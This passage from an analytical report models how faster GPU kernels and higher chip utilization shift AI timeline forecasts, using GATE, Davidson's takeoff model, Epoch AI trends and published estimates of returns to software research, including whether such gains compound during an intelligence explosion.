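An average growth rate can mislead when growth changes along the way. With human researchers and fixed spending plans, growth depends on the date, so a permanent gain removes the last part of the growth needed to reach the milestone. In Davidson's simple version, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. Developers raise the share of chips at the same pace with or without a fivefold gain, but the gain removes the final 0.7 orders of magnitude. Those would have taken about 21 months at the slower rate, so the 1.4-year estimate is somewhat low.

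Once AI does much of the research, growth depends more on how capable AI already is than on the date, so the time a gain saves depends on when it arrives. In the toy calculation for Davidson's model, for example, a later doubling saves less time.

A kernel gain saves more time when other sources of compute growth slow down. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. On current trends, developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. In the breakdown of training compute, longer runs account for 1.5× of the 4.2× yearly growth. If runs stopped lengthening and software still improved 3× a year, effective compute would grow about 8× a year instead of 12.5×, and a threefold kernel gain would save 6.3 months instead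 of 5.2.

The choice of variable also changes the time saved. Suppose physical compute grows 4.2× a year and software follows GATE's equation without the ceiling. A milestone five years away then arrives about seven and a half months early if the forecaster enters the threefold gain as a separate factor, and about four months early if the forecaster enters it as a jump in *S*.

### Deployment jumps and training catches up

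If every serving chip triples its throughput, a company can immediately run three times as many copies of its models. At the 3.3× yearly growth in chip capacity that Epoch AI reports, this equals about 11 months of chip purchases, and a *u* of 1.15 equals about six weeks.

In GATE, the number of digital workers on each automated task triples, but world output hardly changes. The model treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit output. At the start of a simulation, AI can do 10 percent of tasks, and the available compute already supports thousands of times as many digital workers on each of those tasks as there are people on each of the others. By our calculation from the default settings, tripling the number of digital workers raises world output by about 0.02 percent, or roughly 20 billion dollars a year.

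To raise output substantially, AI has to be able to do more tasks, which in GATE depends mainly on the size of the largest training run. Because GATE treats all training as one continuous run, a jump in throughput multiplies only the compute added afterwards. If the run had been growing 10× a year, a gain of *u* makes it larger than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

$$u - (u-1) \times 10^{-t}$$

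after *t* years. A threefold gain gives 1 on the first day, 2.4 after six months and 2.8 after a year.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of this total while the run is inside the FLOP gap, which in *GATE* begins where AI starts to automate new tasks and not at 20 percent of tasks. With 10 percent of tasks automated at the start and a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, the extra share from a gain of *u* is eventually

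$$(1 - 0.1) \times \frac{\log_{10} u}{4}$$

For a *u* of 3, this comes to 10.7 percentage points. A fivefold gain adds 15.7 points and a *u* of 1.15 adds 1.4.

| Time after the threefold gain | Deployed capacity | Largest training run | Extra share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 3× | 1× | 0 points |
| 3 months | 3× | 1.9× | 6 points |
| 6 months | 3× | 2.4× | 8 points |
| 1 year | 3× | 2.8× | 10 points |
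| Eventually | 3× | 3× | 10.7 points |

These extra points give only a temporary lead. At 10× a year, AI takes over another 22.5 percent of all tasks each year, so the model without the gain reaches the same share 5.7 months later, and both eventually reach 100 percent.

GATE's default gap is about 5.9 orders of magnitude rather than 4, which lowers the eventual benefit to about 7 points. The timing matters more. Under the technical paper's defaults, the largest run has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can do any new tasks, even after counting the capability that extra run-time compute adds. A threefold gain at the start of a simulation therefore automates nothing at first, but the run reaches that threshold about six months sooner if it grows 10× a year.

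In practice, a developer who starts a nine-month training run with the new kernels has no finished model until the run ends. It could instead spend three months training the model it had already planned. In either case, capability arrives in a step when training ends, while GATE spreads the increase over time. GATE also has a delay, but its planner can shorten it by moving compute from running AI to training it, since the largest training run at the start equals only 0.5 percent of one year's available compute.

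A gain that applies only to serving has a smaller effect on what AI can do. In GATE, developers can make up for a training run that is too small by spending more compute each time they run the model. A task that needs a training run 10 times as large as the biggest one so far costs 100 times as much to run as it would after a sufficient run. If serving kernels become three times as fast, the penalty falls to about 33 times, the same as if the training run had been 1.7 times as large. The task becomes affordable sooner, but no new tasks become possible, because Epoch fixes a limit on how far run-time compute can replace training. Epoch acknowledges in the paper's limitations that savings at run time don't necessarily widen the range of work AI can do.

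### Checking for double counting

The 4.2× yearly growth in training compute counts operations performed, so it already includes past improvements in utilization. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, researchers prefer to count operations and otherwise work from chip time and a utilization rate, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. If the developer hasn't reported the rate, they infer it from similar models of the same period. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, they multiplied 2,500 days on one V100 chip by the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true utilization was 20 percent, the run used 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

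A forecaster who extrapolates the 4.2× trend should therefore add only the part of a kernel gain that the trend would not have delivered anyway. If utilization has been rising 1.1× a year, the trend already includes a 1.6× gain over the next five years, so a threefold gain over that period adds about 1.9×. The best-guess gain of 1.15× adds nothing if it takes a year and a half or more to arrive, because the trend would have delivered it by then. On this view, ordinary kernel work is already part of the growth in training compute, and only an unusually large or fast gain needs its own entry. The utilization trend is estimated from 22 models and may not be real, so a forecaster could reasonably run the model both with and without the correction.

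Trends in chip capacity don't have this problem. Epoch AI gets its figure of 3.3× a year by counting chips and converting them into H100 equivalents based on their specifications, so better kernels don't change it. Multiplying the trend by *u* is valid after the usual conversion to realized throughput.

The risk of double counting is greatest with price trends. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates, and found that it had fallen by a factor of 13 a year. Someone who uses that figure as the growth rate of *S* has already included every past kernel gain, along with the hardware improvement that GATE tracks separately in *H*.

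| Trend | Rate per year | Does it already include past utilization gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 4.2× | Yes, where researchers counted operations |
| Installed chip capacity (Epoch AI) | 3.3× | No |
| Algorithmic progress (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | Only through longer contexts |
| Effective compute (Davidson and Houlden) | 10× | Yes |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13× | Yes |

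Davidson and Houlden's figure includes utilization because they define software as every source of AI progress other than additional compute, including data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model. Under this definition, faster kernels count as software if compute means chips, but as compute if compute means operations performed.

Gains from new chips can also look like gains from better kernels. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew far more than the chips' combined speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which rose 2.6×. He measured capacity with an index from Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic, so the remaining factor of 1.8 seems to come from hardware that moves data faster. A company's own dashboard would show this change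 as higher utilization, and a forecaster could mistake it for a kernel gain available on the older chips.

A last check is to calculate the utilization that a forecast implies. In Epoch AI's breakdown, chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips in a run 1.69× and training time 1.53×. Their product is 3.65×, less than the 4.17× growth in training compute. Epoch attributes the difference to missing data for some models. But a forecaster who extrapolates all four trends separately is assuming that utilization rises 14 percent a year. Starting from 35 percent of peak, it would reach 69 percent in five years and pass 100 percent in under eight. A threefold kernel gain at the start of that forecast would raise utilization to 105 percent.

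## Testing whether the gain compounds

In the examples so far, people have done all the research, so faster kernels have only brought milestones forward. Once AI systems do research, the same kernels also let a company run more AI researchers and more experiments on its chips. A kernel gain could then speed up the work that leads to later gains.

### The compiler that optimizes itself

The essay *recursion magic* (2008), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a simple case in which the gain does not compound. An optimizing compiler translates source code into fast machine code. Developers can run such a compiler on its own source code to get a faster copy that does the same job. But running the faster copy on that source code produces the same machine code again, because optimization changes a program's speed but not what it does.

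Yudkowsky allows for an exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. A faster copy can try more of them. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and later rounds find optimizations in proportion to its speed. The compiler is then 24 percent faster than the original after the second round, 24.8 percent after the third, and never more than 25 percent. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before. If *k* is that ratio, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first gain, which is finite whenever *k* is below 1.

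Agents that write kernels are in a similar position. The agent that Chen and colleagues ran for a week could have tried more ideas on faster chips, but its attention kernel was already within 1.5× of the chip's peak.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use kernels as their example of a low ceiling, because a kernel that is 50 percent efficient can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts" in areas like this, with progress accelerating and then stalling. By the logic of Amdahl's law, a spurt can also stall because AI improves only part of a job.

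A compiler's extra speed is useful only for compiling, but an AI company can spend freed chip time on research into model architectures, training methods and data. Peak throughput doesn't limit progress in any of those areas.

### Fully automated research on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine a setting where AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware stays constant. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean that progress still accelerates in this setting, which is where a kernel gain is most likely to compound.

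Let software efficiency *S* grow as in GATE, leaving out the ceiling, but with research input *R* measured in labor instead of money:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = g \, R^{\lambda} \, S^{-\phi}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate at the start, λ is the exponent on research, and φ again represents ideas getting harder to find. When AI systems are the researchers, *R* is the number of copies that the chips can run. That number is proportional to throughput and to software efficiency, so *R* = *u* × *S*, with both starting at 1. Substituting gives

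$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = g \, u^{\lambda} \, S^{\lambda-\phi}$$

Progress accelerates if the exponent on *S* is positive. This happens when λ is larger than φ, or equivalently when the returns to software research, *r* = λ/φ, exceed 1. The GATE paper's values for research labor are λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, so *r* is 1.25 and the exponent is 0.08.

The term *u*^λ multiplies growth at every level of *S*. If throughput doubles, *u*^λ rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, and every later stage of progress takes 1/1.32 as long. If a forecaster enters the doubling in *S* instead, growth initially rises by a factor of only 2^0.08, or 1.06, because the model also makes ideas harder to find as *S* rises.

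| Throughput gain | Faster growth, gain entered separately | Faster initial growth, gain entered in *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15× | 1.06× | 1.01× |
| 2× | 1.32× | 1.06× |
| 3× | 1.55× | 1.09× |
| 5× | 1.90× | 1.14× |

Suppose software alone would increase effective compute 10,000-fold in 12 months. Doubling throughput at the start shortens this to 8.6 months if the forecaster enters the gain separately, or 10.8 months if they include it in *S*. In the separate case, the throughput gain replaces the last doubling of software, which saves less than three weeks, and faster research saves the other 2.8 months. A *u* of 1.15, the best guess for kernels alone, saves a little over three weeks in total when entered separately.

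In this calculation, the kernel gain permanently speeds up software research, which compounds. The gain itself doesn't compound, since *u* stays at 2. In the human-driven case, the gain makes milestones arrive earlier by a fixed amount but doesn't change the growth rate.

If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even with full automation, and a kernel gain has a limited effect. It eventually makes effective compute larger by a factor of *u*^(1/(1 − *r*)), which has the same form as the compiler's total. With an *r* of 0.5, doubling throughput eventually quadruples effective compute. Software also has some ultimate ceiling, and once it has reached that ceiling both with and without the kernel gain, the only lasting difference is *u* itself.

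#### Adding experiments

AI research also needs compute for experiments. In their model, Davidson and Houlden give research labor and experiment compute equal weight, with a median λ of 0.6 for the two combined, and hold experiment compute fixed as software improves. But faster kernels raise both inputs, because the same chips run more AI researchers and finish more experiments.

Doubling throughput for everything therefore speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52×, while a *u* of 1.15 on everything speeds it up by 1.09×. If the new kernels speed up only serving, or only the training runs used as experiments, doubling throughput gives 2^0.3, or 1.23×. Doubling software itself gives only 1.04× in their equations.

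In their simulations, doubling the starting speed of progress doubles its speed throughout. But they estimate that deploying fully automated researchers speeds up progress by between 2× and 32×, with a median of 8×, so a 9 percent change from kernels is tiny compared with that uncertainty.

#### Before full automation

A kernel gain speeds up research less while people still do part of the work. If a quarter of research tasks are automated, as in the earlier example from Davidson's model, and λ is 0.4, doubling throughput speeds up software progress by only 7 percent.

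Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in AI capability currently speed up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure seems to be rising.

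Taken literally, those numbers put the feedback at about 60 percent of the strength needed for sustained compounding, a *k* of 0.6 compared with 0.2 for the compiler. If *k* stayed at 0.6, a 1.15× gain in throughput would eventually multiply effective compute by 1.15^2.5, or about 1.42. That amplification is useful, but it is still a one-off increase and could take years to arrive in full.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

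Whether automated research accelerates depends on which side of 1 *r* falls, and the published estimates lie on both sides. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and make five adjustments:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
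- They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes of most are judgment calls, and the estimate of *r* is 4 at an intermediate step and 1.2 at the end. Dropping any one of the last three adjustments would leave *r* well above 1.

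The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume training this AI takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning, so software could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude by matching human efficiency. They add another 4 to 10 for ways to learn more efficiently than people do. For example, they guess that higher-quality data could give a gain of 3× to 300×, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3× to 30×.

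Critics have objected that these are guesses, because the argument gives no reason why better data couldn't be worth 3,000×. Davidson and Houlden largely concede this. They describe their results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement" and single out the distance to the limits as a massive uncertainty.

A kernel gain hardly depends on how much room software has left to improve. Going from 20 percent of peak to 100 percent is a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or 4 to 12 percent of the total room that Davidson and Houlden allow for software. The decline in *r* as software improves matters more. In their median case, *r* falls below 1 after about seven doublings of software, a 160-fold improvement, and progress starts to slow. Faster kernels would bring software to that point sooner but wouldn't increase how much it improves before then.

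#### Newer estimates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research AI gets done per unit of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If capability lags, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, however many AI researchers the chips can run. If efficiency lags, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks.

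Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the ranges chosen for the inputs.

| Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
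| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models |

The table follows Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, which includes work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess programs and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on AI models.

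The return to efficiency is lower than the return to capability in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which makes kernels more relevant. When efficiency is the bottleneck, research output is roughly proportional to the number of AI researchers, so a throughput gain raises output almost one for one. If capability is the bottleneck instead, the added researchers mostly wait for people to finish their tasks.

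Past kernel gains may also have inflated the estimate. Tadepalli bases efficiency mainly on the price trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured. That trend includes savings from better kernels, which can't keep improving indefinitely.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. If kernels supplied 0.10 of the 0.92, about what a 1.1× gain each year would add, the lasting returns would be 0.82/0.86, or 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1. The true correction is probably smaller because Tadepalli averages the price data with three estimates based on training, but a correction of slightly more than 0.06 would be enough to bring the estimate below 1.

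Efficiency progress is also the most important input. According to Tadepalli, knowing its true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. The share of simulations with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Anyone measuring that rate to estimate the chance of an explosion should measure kernel gains separately.

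*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives broader reasons to doubt every estimate of *r*. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period studied, so some apparent software gains, such as those from the transformer, may have depended on larger training runs. Researchers also have to decide whose work counts as input, since AI progress draws on neighboring fields. Finally, economists have tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, far slower than they would in an intelligence explosion. These objections seem strong, and they apply to the 0.4 and 0.32 in the derivation above as much as to anyone's median estimate.

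In its December 2025 model, AI Futures (2025), the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than it had before. A significant reason was that it had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before full automation. In a 2026 update, AI Futures reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, thanks to better modeling and evidence. Most of the kernel gains measured so far would arrive before full automation, so a lower estimate of the early speedup also means less compounding from them.

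### Compute bottlenecks

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI researchers multiply while the chips stay the same, they may end up waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

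*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is research labor, and ρ measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. *Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. When ρ is below 0, the pace has a ceiling for a given *K*. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ goes to zero and *Y* approaches *K* × 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2 and *K* still at 1, the ceiling is 2⁵, so unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress by at most 32×.

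The ceiling rises from 4× at a ρ of −0.5 to 1,024× at a ρ of −0.1. Epoch AI has argued for a ρ of about −0.4, based on a study of labor and machinery in manufacturing. That value implies a ceiling of about 6×.

The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so doubling usable compute doubles it, from 32× to 64× in this example. Faster kernels can double usable compute on the same chips. They also double the number of AI researchers, and doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The table compares this with doubling either input alone, using ρ = −0.2.

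| What doubles | Pace when labor has grown 100-fold | Pace when labor has grown a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0× | 23.6× |
| Research labor only | 7.2× | 24.5× |
| Compute for experiments only | 9.7× | 45.1× |
| Both | 12.0× | 47.1× |

When labor is already abundant, a kernel that only helps serve more AI researchers adds almost nothing, while one that speeds up experiments nearly doubles the pace. A tight compute bottleneck therefore makes an explosion less likely but makes kernels for training more valuable. The benefit is still limited, because a fleet at 20 percent of peak could gain at most fivefold, which would raise the ceiling from 32× to 160×. A *u* of 1.15 would raise it to about 37×.

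Forethought doubts that the bottleneck is this tight. It argues that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case bottlenecks would matter little until labor had grown by about five orders of magnitude.

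Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, they can run twice as many experiments at that level. Skeptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments fell because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute.

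Faster kernels don't settle that dispute either. They allow more experiments near the frontier only if the developer keeps its largest run the same size. If the developer also uses the new kernels to double the size of that run, an experiment with 1 percent of the run's compute takes as long as before.

Even Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year on existing hardware. Direct evidence on AI research is little help. Tadepalli notes that some estimates find labor can't replace compute in AI research at all, while others find it can do so easily.

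#### If only compute drives algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume an extreme form of the bottleneck. In their main model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding AI researchers has no effect and a software intelligence explosion is impossible. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable.

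In this model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute, and one cited estimate puts that multiple at 0.95 for OpenAI. If kernels double throughput, the developer can run twice as many experiments, and algorithms improve faster for a while. Ideas then get harder to find and growth returns to its old rate, leaving algorithms 2^0.95, or about 1.93, times as efficient as they would have been. Because the training run also performs twice as many operations, effective compute ends up about 3.9 times as high.

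In another version, human researchers contribute about two-thirds of the research input. Doubling throughput then eventually multiplies effective compute by about 2.5.

Neither version gives a lasting increase in the growth rate. In the compute-only version, a kernel gain brings every milestone forward by the time compute would have taken to grow by the same factor. If compute grows 3.3× a year, as the world's chip capacity has, doubling throughput brings each milestone forward by seven months.

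A kernel gain benefits research in both the compute-only model and the fully automated case, but the benefit lasts for different lengths of time. A forecaster who treats the gain as a one-time increase in the size of training runs, and assumes it has no effect on experiments, is probably leaving out part of its effect even if no explosion is possible.

### Headroom that keeps coming back

Kernel gains could fall between a one-off boost and a compounding input if the gap between actual and peak throughput reopens with each new chip or model design. On the page for Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel points out that OpenAI's sparser models and Anthropic's denser ones favor different hardware. Each pairing of model and chip therefore needs its own kernels.

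These gains can recur for as long as designs keep changing, but they don't accumulate. Suppose a company replaces its chips every two years with ones that have twice the peak throughput. Kernel engineers raise utilization on each new chip from 20 percent to 40 percent by the next replacement. A forecaster who multiplies these two twofold gains would expect useful throughput to rise fourfold every two years, or 1,024-fold over a decade. It rises only twofold every two years, or 32-fold over a decade, because utilization falls back to 20 percent with each new chip.

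AI can shorten the time it takes to close the gap. In a video Anthropic made for investors before selling shares to the public, co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months of work (transcript in Willison, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help, and wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels.

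Once a model runs, it can still need weeks of tuning to run fast, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on AMD's MI355X. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to impress investors. Still, a reduction from months to days is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Brown also says that "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for ways to get more from the same chips, "stack" and could arrive faster and faster as Claude learns to find them on its own. That is plausible for the kind he gives as an example, which trains the same model with a quarter of the compute. Kernel gains on one chip also multiply together, but only up to the chip's peak performance.

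Closing the gap faster also has a limited benefit. In the earlier example of a model that stays in service for a year, cutting tuning from six months to two raised average throughput 1.10-fold, and instant tuning would raise it only 1.14-fold. With fully automated research and a λ of 0.4, a lasting 1.14-fold gain speeds up software progress by about 5 percent.

Fast tuning becomes more important if AI research speeds up and companies replace their models more often. Suppose a new model starts at 50 percent of its potential throughput and takes six months to tune fully, but stays in service for only three. Throughput would reach 75 percent before the next model arrived, averaging 62.5 percent. If agents finished the tuning in three days, the average would be about 99 percent, or 1.6 times as high. Even if the chips stayed the same, new model designs would still cause this problem. Much of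 what AI kernel writers contribute during a takeoff could therefore be preventing a loss of throughput that forecasts don't include. A forecaster who assumes constant utilization while model generations get shorter is already assuming that this work gets done.
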